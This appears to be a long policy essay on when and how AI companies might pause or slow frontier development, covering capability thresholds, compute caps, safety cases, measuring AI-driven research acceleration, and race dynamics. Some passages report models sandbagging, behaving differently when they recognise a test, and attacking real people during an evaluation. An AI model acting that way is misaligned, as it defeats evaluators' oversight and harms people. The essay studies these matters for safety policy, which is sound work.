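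The entry-level test was the easiest to picture because it described a job that people at the company held. A model could pass it long before it could run a research programme, so the test was useful as an early warning. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, when it made the historical pace of progress its only test. Anthropic wrote then that adding earlier or easier thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible", and that sentence remains in the July version.

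The February wording was hard to apply because it depended on what a model could have done for AI progress between 2018 and 2024, and nobody can rerun those years. In April, Anthropic replaced it with two criteria, either of which is enough. One is met if the company's models could do the work of its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. For example, if the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet the criterion, but models that needed $6 billion would not.

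The word "entire" makes this a strict test. Models that could replace only 95 per cent of the researchers would fail it, even if research were already moving much faster. The cost limit can also delay the trigger, though perhaps not for long if computing gets cheaper. The alternative, an acceleration test, covers cases where progress has sped up but people still do some of the work. It measures the pace of AI progress as a whole, so it is not strictly a capability threshold.

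Anthropic illustrates doubling the pace with the same growth rates as the earlier overhang example, in which effective training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one. Effective training then grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18, because each year's gain multiplies the last one's.

Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Half of the progress in its example comes from computing power, whose growth depends on how fast suppliers can build chips and data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three ordinary years of efficiency gains in one, so AI would have to triple the pace of efficiency research to double the pace of progress overall.

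OpenAI's lagging indicator is much more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. By Anthropic's figures, a fivefold pace would multiply effective training by 9 five times in a year, for a total increase of about 59,000 times. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and start from different baselines. OpenAI's higher threshold comes with an explicit halt, while Anthropic's lower one obliges it to delay only in certain situations involving competitors.

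Anthropic requires faster progress, and it must also be plausible that automation, rather than a larger staff or more computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In April, Anthropic added the condition that a continuation of the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration. In July it changed "could" to "seems likely to", which is harder to show.

Under Anthropic's other change in July, AI no longer meets the threshold by only keeping progress steady. Suppose effective training grew ninefold a year before AI helped, and would by now have slowed to threefold because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth also multiply to nine. This could have met the threshold under the April wording. The July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest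 pace, measured over at least three model generations, that the company saw before AI contributed significantly. In this example, that would be 81-fold growth a year.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If whatever is slowing progress keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there may be a strong case that the pace will stay level. This makes sense if the main worry is speed, but a developer that already depends on its models for half of its progress also has good reason to worry about hidden faults or sabotage in their work. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, but there it plans to publish reports describing the risks and its monitoring, not to delay. A level pace could also end abruptly. If a chip shortage had been holding progress back and then eased, the same models could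 push the company past the threshold with little warning.

The July rewrite made part of the test easier to check, because a company can work out its past pace from its records. The test still requires a second comparison, with the pace the company would have had without AI, which can only be estimated. It also applies when Anthropic expects a doubling that it has not yet seen, so the company can act before the acceleration arrives. Anthropic relied on such expectations when it said in November that it had met the threshold.

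### Triggers that do not depend on ability

A company or government could instead tie a slowdown to something other than what models can do. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, which lets people praise or attack schemes that no one has proposed. Some of the main proposals are limits that apply from the start, which avoids arguments about whether a threshold has been reached.

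| Trigger or limit | What it catches | What it misses | How easily a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Large training runs, before the model exists | Better methods, and any training the limit leaves out | Large runs are hard to hide, but work can move to stages that do not count |
| Computing power used for AI research | Most ways of improving models | How dangerous a particular model is | Fairly easily, by relabelling research, unless auditors look closely |
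| Missing safety case | Any danger that reviewers ask about | Dangers outside the argument, such as stolen methods | Easily, while there is no agreed standard of proof |
| Fixed waiting period | Use of new models to build their successors | Misuse, theft and older models | By making many upgrades too small to count as new models |
| Incident | Failures that tests did not predict | Harm already done, and faults nobody notices | By looking less closely or calling an event minor |

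Developers can tell before a training run starts whether it will exceed a limit on computing power, because they can calculate how much it will use. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit can achieve what would previously have taken nine times as much computing power. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit or, as MIRI proposes, also restrict research into better methods.

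In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much computing it uses. His measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it did not see during training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures it on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Unlike a limit on computing power, such a limit would take better pretraining methods into account.

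Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so their scales are not comparable, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A shared set of test texts might solve that problem. His other objection is harder to answer. If developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model earns rewards for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. His figures show that a pretraining measure can miss differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5.

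According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits would again require a definition of human ability, unless the companies can find a technical measure to use instead.

A cap on research computing covers reinforcement learning and experiments with new methods as well as pretraining. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. It also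 devotes more to safeguards and other research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. They do not expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

The weak point is how research is labelled, because auditors can count chips but would also have to decide whether an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable is safety research. Developers could also increase safety research without capping capabilities research. The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75 per cent, taking computing power from customers and concentrating the safety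 work early on cut it to 51 per cent. When the chance was 25 per cent, the same approach cut it to 14 per cent. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. They depend on the assumption that more computing power for safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers later risk. If safety research is slow for other reasons, a cap would help by giving it more time.

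### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If the trigger is a safety case, a company stops unless it can show that the model is safe enough, whereas a capability threshold lets it continue until it concludes that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations use safety cases. The company says that lists of specific safeguards proved too rigid for future models, so it now asks for strong arguments that catastrophic risk is low. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and would prefer that third parties judge the arguments.

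In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) rejects a scheme in which outside auditors review the case for deploying each model and the company halts development if they are not convinced. Westover thinks this would not be a good plan even if there were a perfect way to tell whether a deployment would do direct harm. Spies could steal research methods from a company that had never built a dangerous model and use them to build one. A company that waits until it is near the danger may also be unable to stop as quickly as it expected.

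Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their judgement while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would probably carry on as before with the auditors' approval. The scheme might also discourage companies from releasing models or running tests that would reveal their abilities, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do. A diplomatic objection is that rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious by accepting a disadvantage.

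The AI Futures Project's own earlier work offers the best reply to some of this. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) described a well-run system based on risk assessment as "ideal". Such a system would give companies a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them advance when they had a strong safety case. They would then have more time to use capable models for safety research and other benefits. A fixed cap, by contrast, slows safe and dangerous work alike. But the group worried that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves it open to incompetence or bad faith in government.

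Westover's point about security also depends on how broad the safety case is. Anthropic's recommendations for automated AI R&D call for an argument that covers malicious insiders and theft of model weights, including by leading states, so an auditor who applied them would have to consider security. The recommendations do not explicitly cover stolen research methods, so part of Westover's objection still applies. Westover also admits that poor security is not a decisive reason to stop now, because it might be better to continue until models can help secure the company and pause then.

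The objection about judgement is harder to answer, because a rule that makes stopping the default is only as strict as the people who decide which arguments are good enough. For now, Westover prefers limits that need less judgement, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI R&D, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. That science could eventually make safety cases more useful for deciding when to lift a limit than they are now for deciding when to impose one.

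### Waiting periods and incidents

A waiting period is a simple limit of this kind. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and would let a government agency extend the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic keeps to its experimental 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, he expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

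In the same modelling, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues has an effect of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect, partly because it applies again to each new model and partly because it limits how much the models themselves can contribute to research.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on applying it to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could reach the same capabilities through a series of modest upgrades without waiting. The wording would also need to specify when the wait starts, since developers can keep training a model after staff have begun to use it. Whatever its length, the wait does nothing to stop customers from misusing a model or thieves from copying it.

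A trigger based on an incident would not require a forecast of what a model might do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards, alongside early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. The rules on safety incidents in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework cover containment and investigation but do not mention pausing development. A company that wanted incidents to trigger a pause would have to say which ones count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harm starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but even a pause triggered at that lower level would come after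 a disaster.

The trigger would have to be a smaller event, such as a model escaping its test environment. But then the companies that monitored their models most closely would find the most incidents and have to pause most often, while a company with poor monitoring could keep going. A model that was good at hiding sabotage would also leave no incident to report.

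## How a company would know that the trigger has been reached

In a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold for automated AI R&D, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. About a week before the filing, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" it. Zinner points out that the two November documents are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. Even so, nothing directly measures when a company meets such a threshold, so its executives have to judge from tests, internal records and forecasts, all of which can mislead them.

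### From a trained model to a signed decision

A company must first choose its tests. Anthropic's early policy set some details in advance, such as spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a general duty to make the case that a model is far enough from the threshold. Its reasons were that tests written in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be. These reasons are fair, but a company that picks its tests after seeing the model has more freedom to pick ones that give a convenient result.

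Tests can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. That would have required harder tasks, which take time to build. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices about what to measure, and because the results fitted the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than a test the model had clearly failed.

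The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A low score may only show that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. Outsiders find elicitation harder. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as outsiders do. METR (2026) took an early look at Mythos 5.2 with only the kind of remote access that software developers get, plus some information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but said it was uncertain. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and then even skilled evaluators would record too low a score.

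Someone then has to interpret the results and sign off on a decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the criticism after the decision, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Doubters inside the company therefore have several chances to object, but the chief executive, who shares the final decision, also runs the business.

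A further difficulty near human-level capability is that models may by then have done much of the research behind the assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that these models might also be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. This review may catch mistakes, but it adds little assurance against the possibility that Claude itself is untrustworthy.

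### The zone of ambiguity

A test that can show a model lacks a dangerous ability often cannot show that a model has it. A model that fails textbook questions about pathogens is unlikely to be much help to someone building a biological weapon, so failing a quick written test is enough to show that the risk is low. If a model answers every question correctly, the test no longer shows that the risk is low, but the model may still not be much help, because making a weapon takes laboratory skills and equipment that a written test does not cover.

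Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". To find out more, it supported a large wet-lab trial (one involving real laboratory work). The results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

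A slow trial can still be useful if it finds danger, since a newer and stronger model is probably at least as dangerous. But if the trial finds that the old model gave little help, the result is almost no evidence about the new one, so a company releasing models every few months can hardly ever use slow trials to rule out a danger.

The same doubt now applies to the next threshold. In the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has tighter restrictions.) Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

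When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it took precautions as if the model had. It activated its third safety level, ASL-3, for this reason in May 2025. Anthropic describes the burden on the company as reasonable. If the precautions had proved unnecessary, the company would have annoyed some legitimate users and could have relaxed its classifiers later.

A pause would cost a company much more than adding safeguards. Suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If safeguards would cost 1% of revenue, it can add them and carry on. If it has to stop training, it gives up its next model over what is probably a false alarm. It also has no obvious time to resume, because a study that could settle whether the model crossed the threshold may take longer than the model stays current. Each new model is likely to raise the same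 doubt, so a company that paused whenever the evidence was ambiguous might hardly ever train.

Required safeguards may also be out of reach. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND that describes its highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". A company that suspected it had reached the trigger and paused until it met that standard would be waiting for something it could not achieve alone. It could not expect others to join in either. Anthropic found that, because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak public case for action by rivals and governments.

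An ambiguous result does not make it safe to continue. Karnofsky expected developers to pause at the first warning signs, and on that view such a result is reason enough to stop. But the company would then have to make the largest sacrifice its policy requires with little proof that it was necessary.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated R&D if its models could replace its whole research staff (the replacement test) or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress (the acceleration test). The company has published several dramatic-looking figures that bear on these tests.

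One possible indicator is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. Anthropic said this was more than 80% in May 2026, and Infobae reported in October that it had passed 90% in September, according to a securities filing. The figure doesn't measure who decides what code to write. Anthropic distinguishes between fixing a broken button, investigating why a network is slow, and choosing what a team should build next. Claude could write nearly all the code while doing only the first kind of work. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, but nobody involved thinks that AI progress is 45 times as fast.

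A better measure for the replacement test is how much research Claude leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the result depends partly on how they apply the word "led". The average also gives little information about the hardest tasks, all of which the replacement test requires. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude already leads.

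People also disagree about what the 26% means. In an exchange reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to caution. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business, and a company does not usually stop work because of a number that its chief executive sees that way.

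Evaluators could test research judgement more directly by asking models to design experiments for open-ended problems and comparing their designs with those of human experts. If the same coding agent carried out every experiment, differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

Even a model that beat the experts might not meet the replacement test. The evaluators would have chosen the problems, and deciding which problems to work on is a large part of running a laboratory. Research staff may also have to coordinate long projects or supervise training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

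### Asking the staff

A company can also ask researchers whether a model could replace them. Anthropic did this for its February *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic relied on the answers partly because the model had scored too near the top on other tests for those tests to be informative.

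METR reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the granularity of the question and the way Anthropic had framed it (METR, 2026). In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also noted that one answer was missing. It did not think the report adequately supported its own conclusion.

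The form of the question matters because a threshold is about risk. If staff can answer only yes or no, someone who sees a 40% chance will answer no, as will someone who sees none, so everyone could answer no while believing the chance was substantial. The question also asked staff to predict how far colleagues could improve the model's tools in three months, and people at AI companies have often been surprised by how much changes in that time.

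By the autumn, informal staff reports suggested the opposite. Anthropic employees put the speedup they got from internal models at about twelvefold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares this with the speedup needed to double overall progress. If AI speeds up research on methods but not the growth of computing power, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out faster when research speeds up.

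Cotra's estimate is close to the staff's, which makes a large speedup more believable. But the comparison is rough, because her result depends on how much labour and computing each contribute, and staff who are asked how much faster they work may think of the tasks where AI helps most.

### How close 1.97 is to two

The acceleration test should be easier to check than the replacement test, because it measures progress that the company can observe. In practice, the estimates are almost exactly at the threshold, so it is still hard to tell whether the company has reached it.

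In its public report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close the decision was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

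METR then spent several months on a much deeper investigation. Anthropic gave it internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to derive the speedup due to AI alone.

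| Estimate | Pace, where 1 is the baseline | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, plausibly above | The company's overall judgement | Brinsa |
| METR's calculation from that report | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | Brinsa |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 | Mowshowitz |
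| AI's part of that acceleration | About 1.7 | METR's guess of 80% | Lifland and colleagues |

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate of about twice the earlier pace makes this a natural reading. But the threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If some of the speedup came from more staff or computing power, AI's own contribution is closer to 1.7 times, below the required doubling. With a range of 1.3 to 3, the evidence is consistent with either conclusion.

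Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly. But the public then has to trust METR's account of data that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

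In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That date was a week after Anthropic made the acceleration test harder to meet, and almost four months before it announced that the test had been met. If METR is right on both points, the models crossed the threshold without immediately becoming catastrophically dangerous, as one would want from an early warning. But the warning is of little use if the company recognises it four months late, while progress may be twice as fast as usual.

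### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

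A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% does not measure how far the results are wrong. Anthropic's narrower measure uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's cutoff for this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Nobody can correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

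One small experiment suggests that knowing it is being tested can greatly change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a company that finds its model rarely cheats in tests could have learned mainly how the model behaves when it knows it is being watched.

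Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

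This problem is most serious for tests of what a model is inclined to do, and so for any claim that a model is safe enough for development to continue. A test of ability has the narrower weakness that a model might deliberately score low. The acceleration test is less exposed because it measures actual progress across a whole company, which would be hard for one model to disguise.

In another part of the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and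 were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change any conclusions. The reviewers were reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities. That reassurance will weaken as the company approaches a threshold for greater ability, which is when it would have to decide whether to pause.

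### The incentive not to declare

A company that has committed to pause, and that judges the evidence itself, has a reason to conclude that the trigger has not been reached. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a higher threshold had been reached could have required very expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive not to declare thresholds as a reason for changing the policy, since it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

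A company can wrongly conclude that it hasn't reached the trigger even if nobody lies. When a result is ambiguous, staff can ask for another test, question whether the old one was realistic, or wait for the next model. Each of these may be a reasonable scientific response. But if the company pursues them more eagerly when a result might stop its work than when it allows work to continue, its errors will mostly be failures to recognize that the trigger has been reached.

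Removing the pause reduces this pressure. Anthropic's record is consistent with this, since it declared that it had reached the R&D threshold less than nine months after it stopped promising, in February 2026, to halt there. But a single case can't show what it would have done under the old rules, and the evidence had also become much stronger by November. Removing the pause makes it easier for a company to admit that it has reached the trigger, but the obvious drawback is that the company no longer has to stop there.

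A company could keep the pause but require itself to show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this in principle. But when the evidence is ambiguous, the company cannot make a strong case either way, so a strict reading would stop it at almost every model, and the company itself decides how strict to be. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then. He also expects them to respond to a model that is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, which suggests that he sees the written threshold as only part of how they decide.

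Outside review is the most direct way to address a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the R&D threshold and has significant redactions. But Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, so it can avoid the review by not declaring that it is. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review without such a declaration, which closes part of this gap if the Trust uses that power. Williams and Freund objected that under the February version, Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". External review only partly resolves this objection, because the reviewers depend on the company for their evidence. Evaluators embedded inside the company should see more, but they can't order it to declare that a model is past the threshold.

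Companies could also publish their estimate and its range, as METR's remark about "roughly two" implies, instead of only whether they think they have crossed the threshold. Readers in August would then have seen that Anthropic was close to its threshold, and the company would have had less to gain from placing itself just below it. But the estimate would still come from the company's own data. A single published number can also become a target, and Anthropic has already rewritten the definition behind this estimate twice since February.

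## Competitive pressure to continue

A company that admits it has reached its trigger still has to decide whether to stop, and the decision depends partly on what its rivals will do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 in which they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company from slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if neither did. Whether AI companies are in that position depends on how much they stand to lose.

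### A model with two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies each decide, once and at the same time, whether to pause or continue. If only one continues, it wins the whole market, worth V. If both make the same choice, each gets V/2. A catastrophe costs each company L. Its probability is 20% if both continue, 15% if only one does and 5% if neither does. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

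The table gives the expected payoffs when V is 100. For example, if both companies continue and L is 200, each gets 50 − 0.20 × 200 = 10.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if L = 200 | Payoffs if L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 20% | 10 each | −70 each |
| One continues, one pauses | 15% | 70 for continuing, −30 for pausing | 10 for continuing, −90 for pausing |
| Both pause | 5% | 40 each | 20 each |

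When L is 200, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival continues, a company gets 10 by continuing and −30 by pausing. If its rival pauses, it gets 70 by continuing and 40 by pausing. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 10 each, though each would have got 40 if both had paused.

When L is 600, a company whose rival continues still does better by continuing (−70) than by pausing (−90). But if the rival pauses, pausing gives 20 and continuing gives only 10, so each company will pause if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 20q − 90(1 − q) and continuing is worth 10q − 70(1 − q), so pausing is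 better only when q is above two-thirds.

A mutual pause holds if neither company gains by breaking it. This requires V/2 − 0.05L to be at least V − 0.15L, which simplifies to 0.10L ≥ V/2. A company does better by pausing alone than by continuing only if −0.15L is greater than V/2 − 0.20L, which simplifies to 0.05L > V/2. With V at 100, L must be at least 500 for a mutual pause to hold and above 1,000 for a company to pause alone.

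A company's financial losses cannot reach ten times the value of its market, so L can be that large only if the decision-makers also count the loss of their own lives, their families or the rest of humanity. Executives who think only as investors are therefore likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, even if they accept the same probabilities as executives who think about survival.

Both conditions depend on how much one company's choice changes the risk, not on the overall level of risk. The incentives would be the same if the probabilities were 60%, 55% and 45%. This helps explain why published models disagree. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out when players compare their options, so they race no matter how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that there is no danger unless somebody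 builds superintelligence, which makes restraint much more valuable. A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn that race into a stag hunt if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

### Time, secrecy and more rivals

Real companies decide repeatedly whether to slow down, and they can react to each other's decisions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the threat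 of a new race can keep both firms to a pause.

In the middle range, a firm that tries to slow down alone and fails can lose fairly little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The parameters are invented, but the result supports Irving's proposal that a company should pause and then resume if nobody follows.

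Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms keep new models hidden before releasing them, a firm that breaks a mutual pause can build a longer lead before anyone responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the pause may survive only if that delay is short enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about agreements between countries, adds that computing power keeps growing even during a pause that both sides honour. A secret project could therefore need less time to reach the capability level where development stopped if it began in the third year of a pause rather than the first, leaving less time to catch it.

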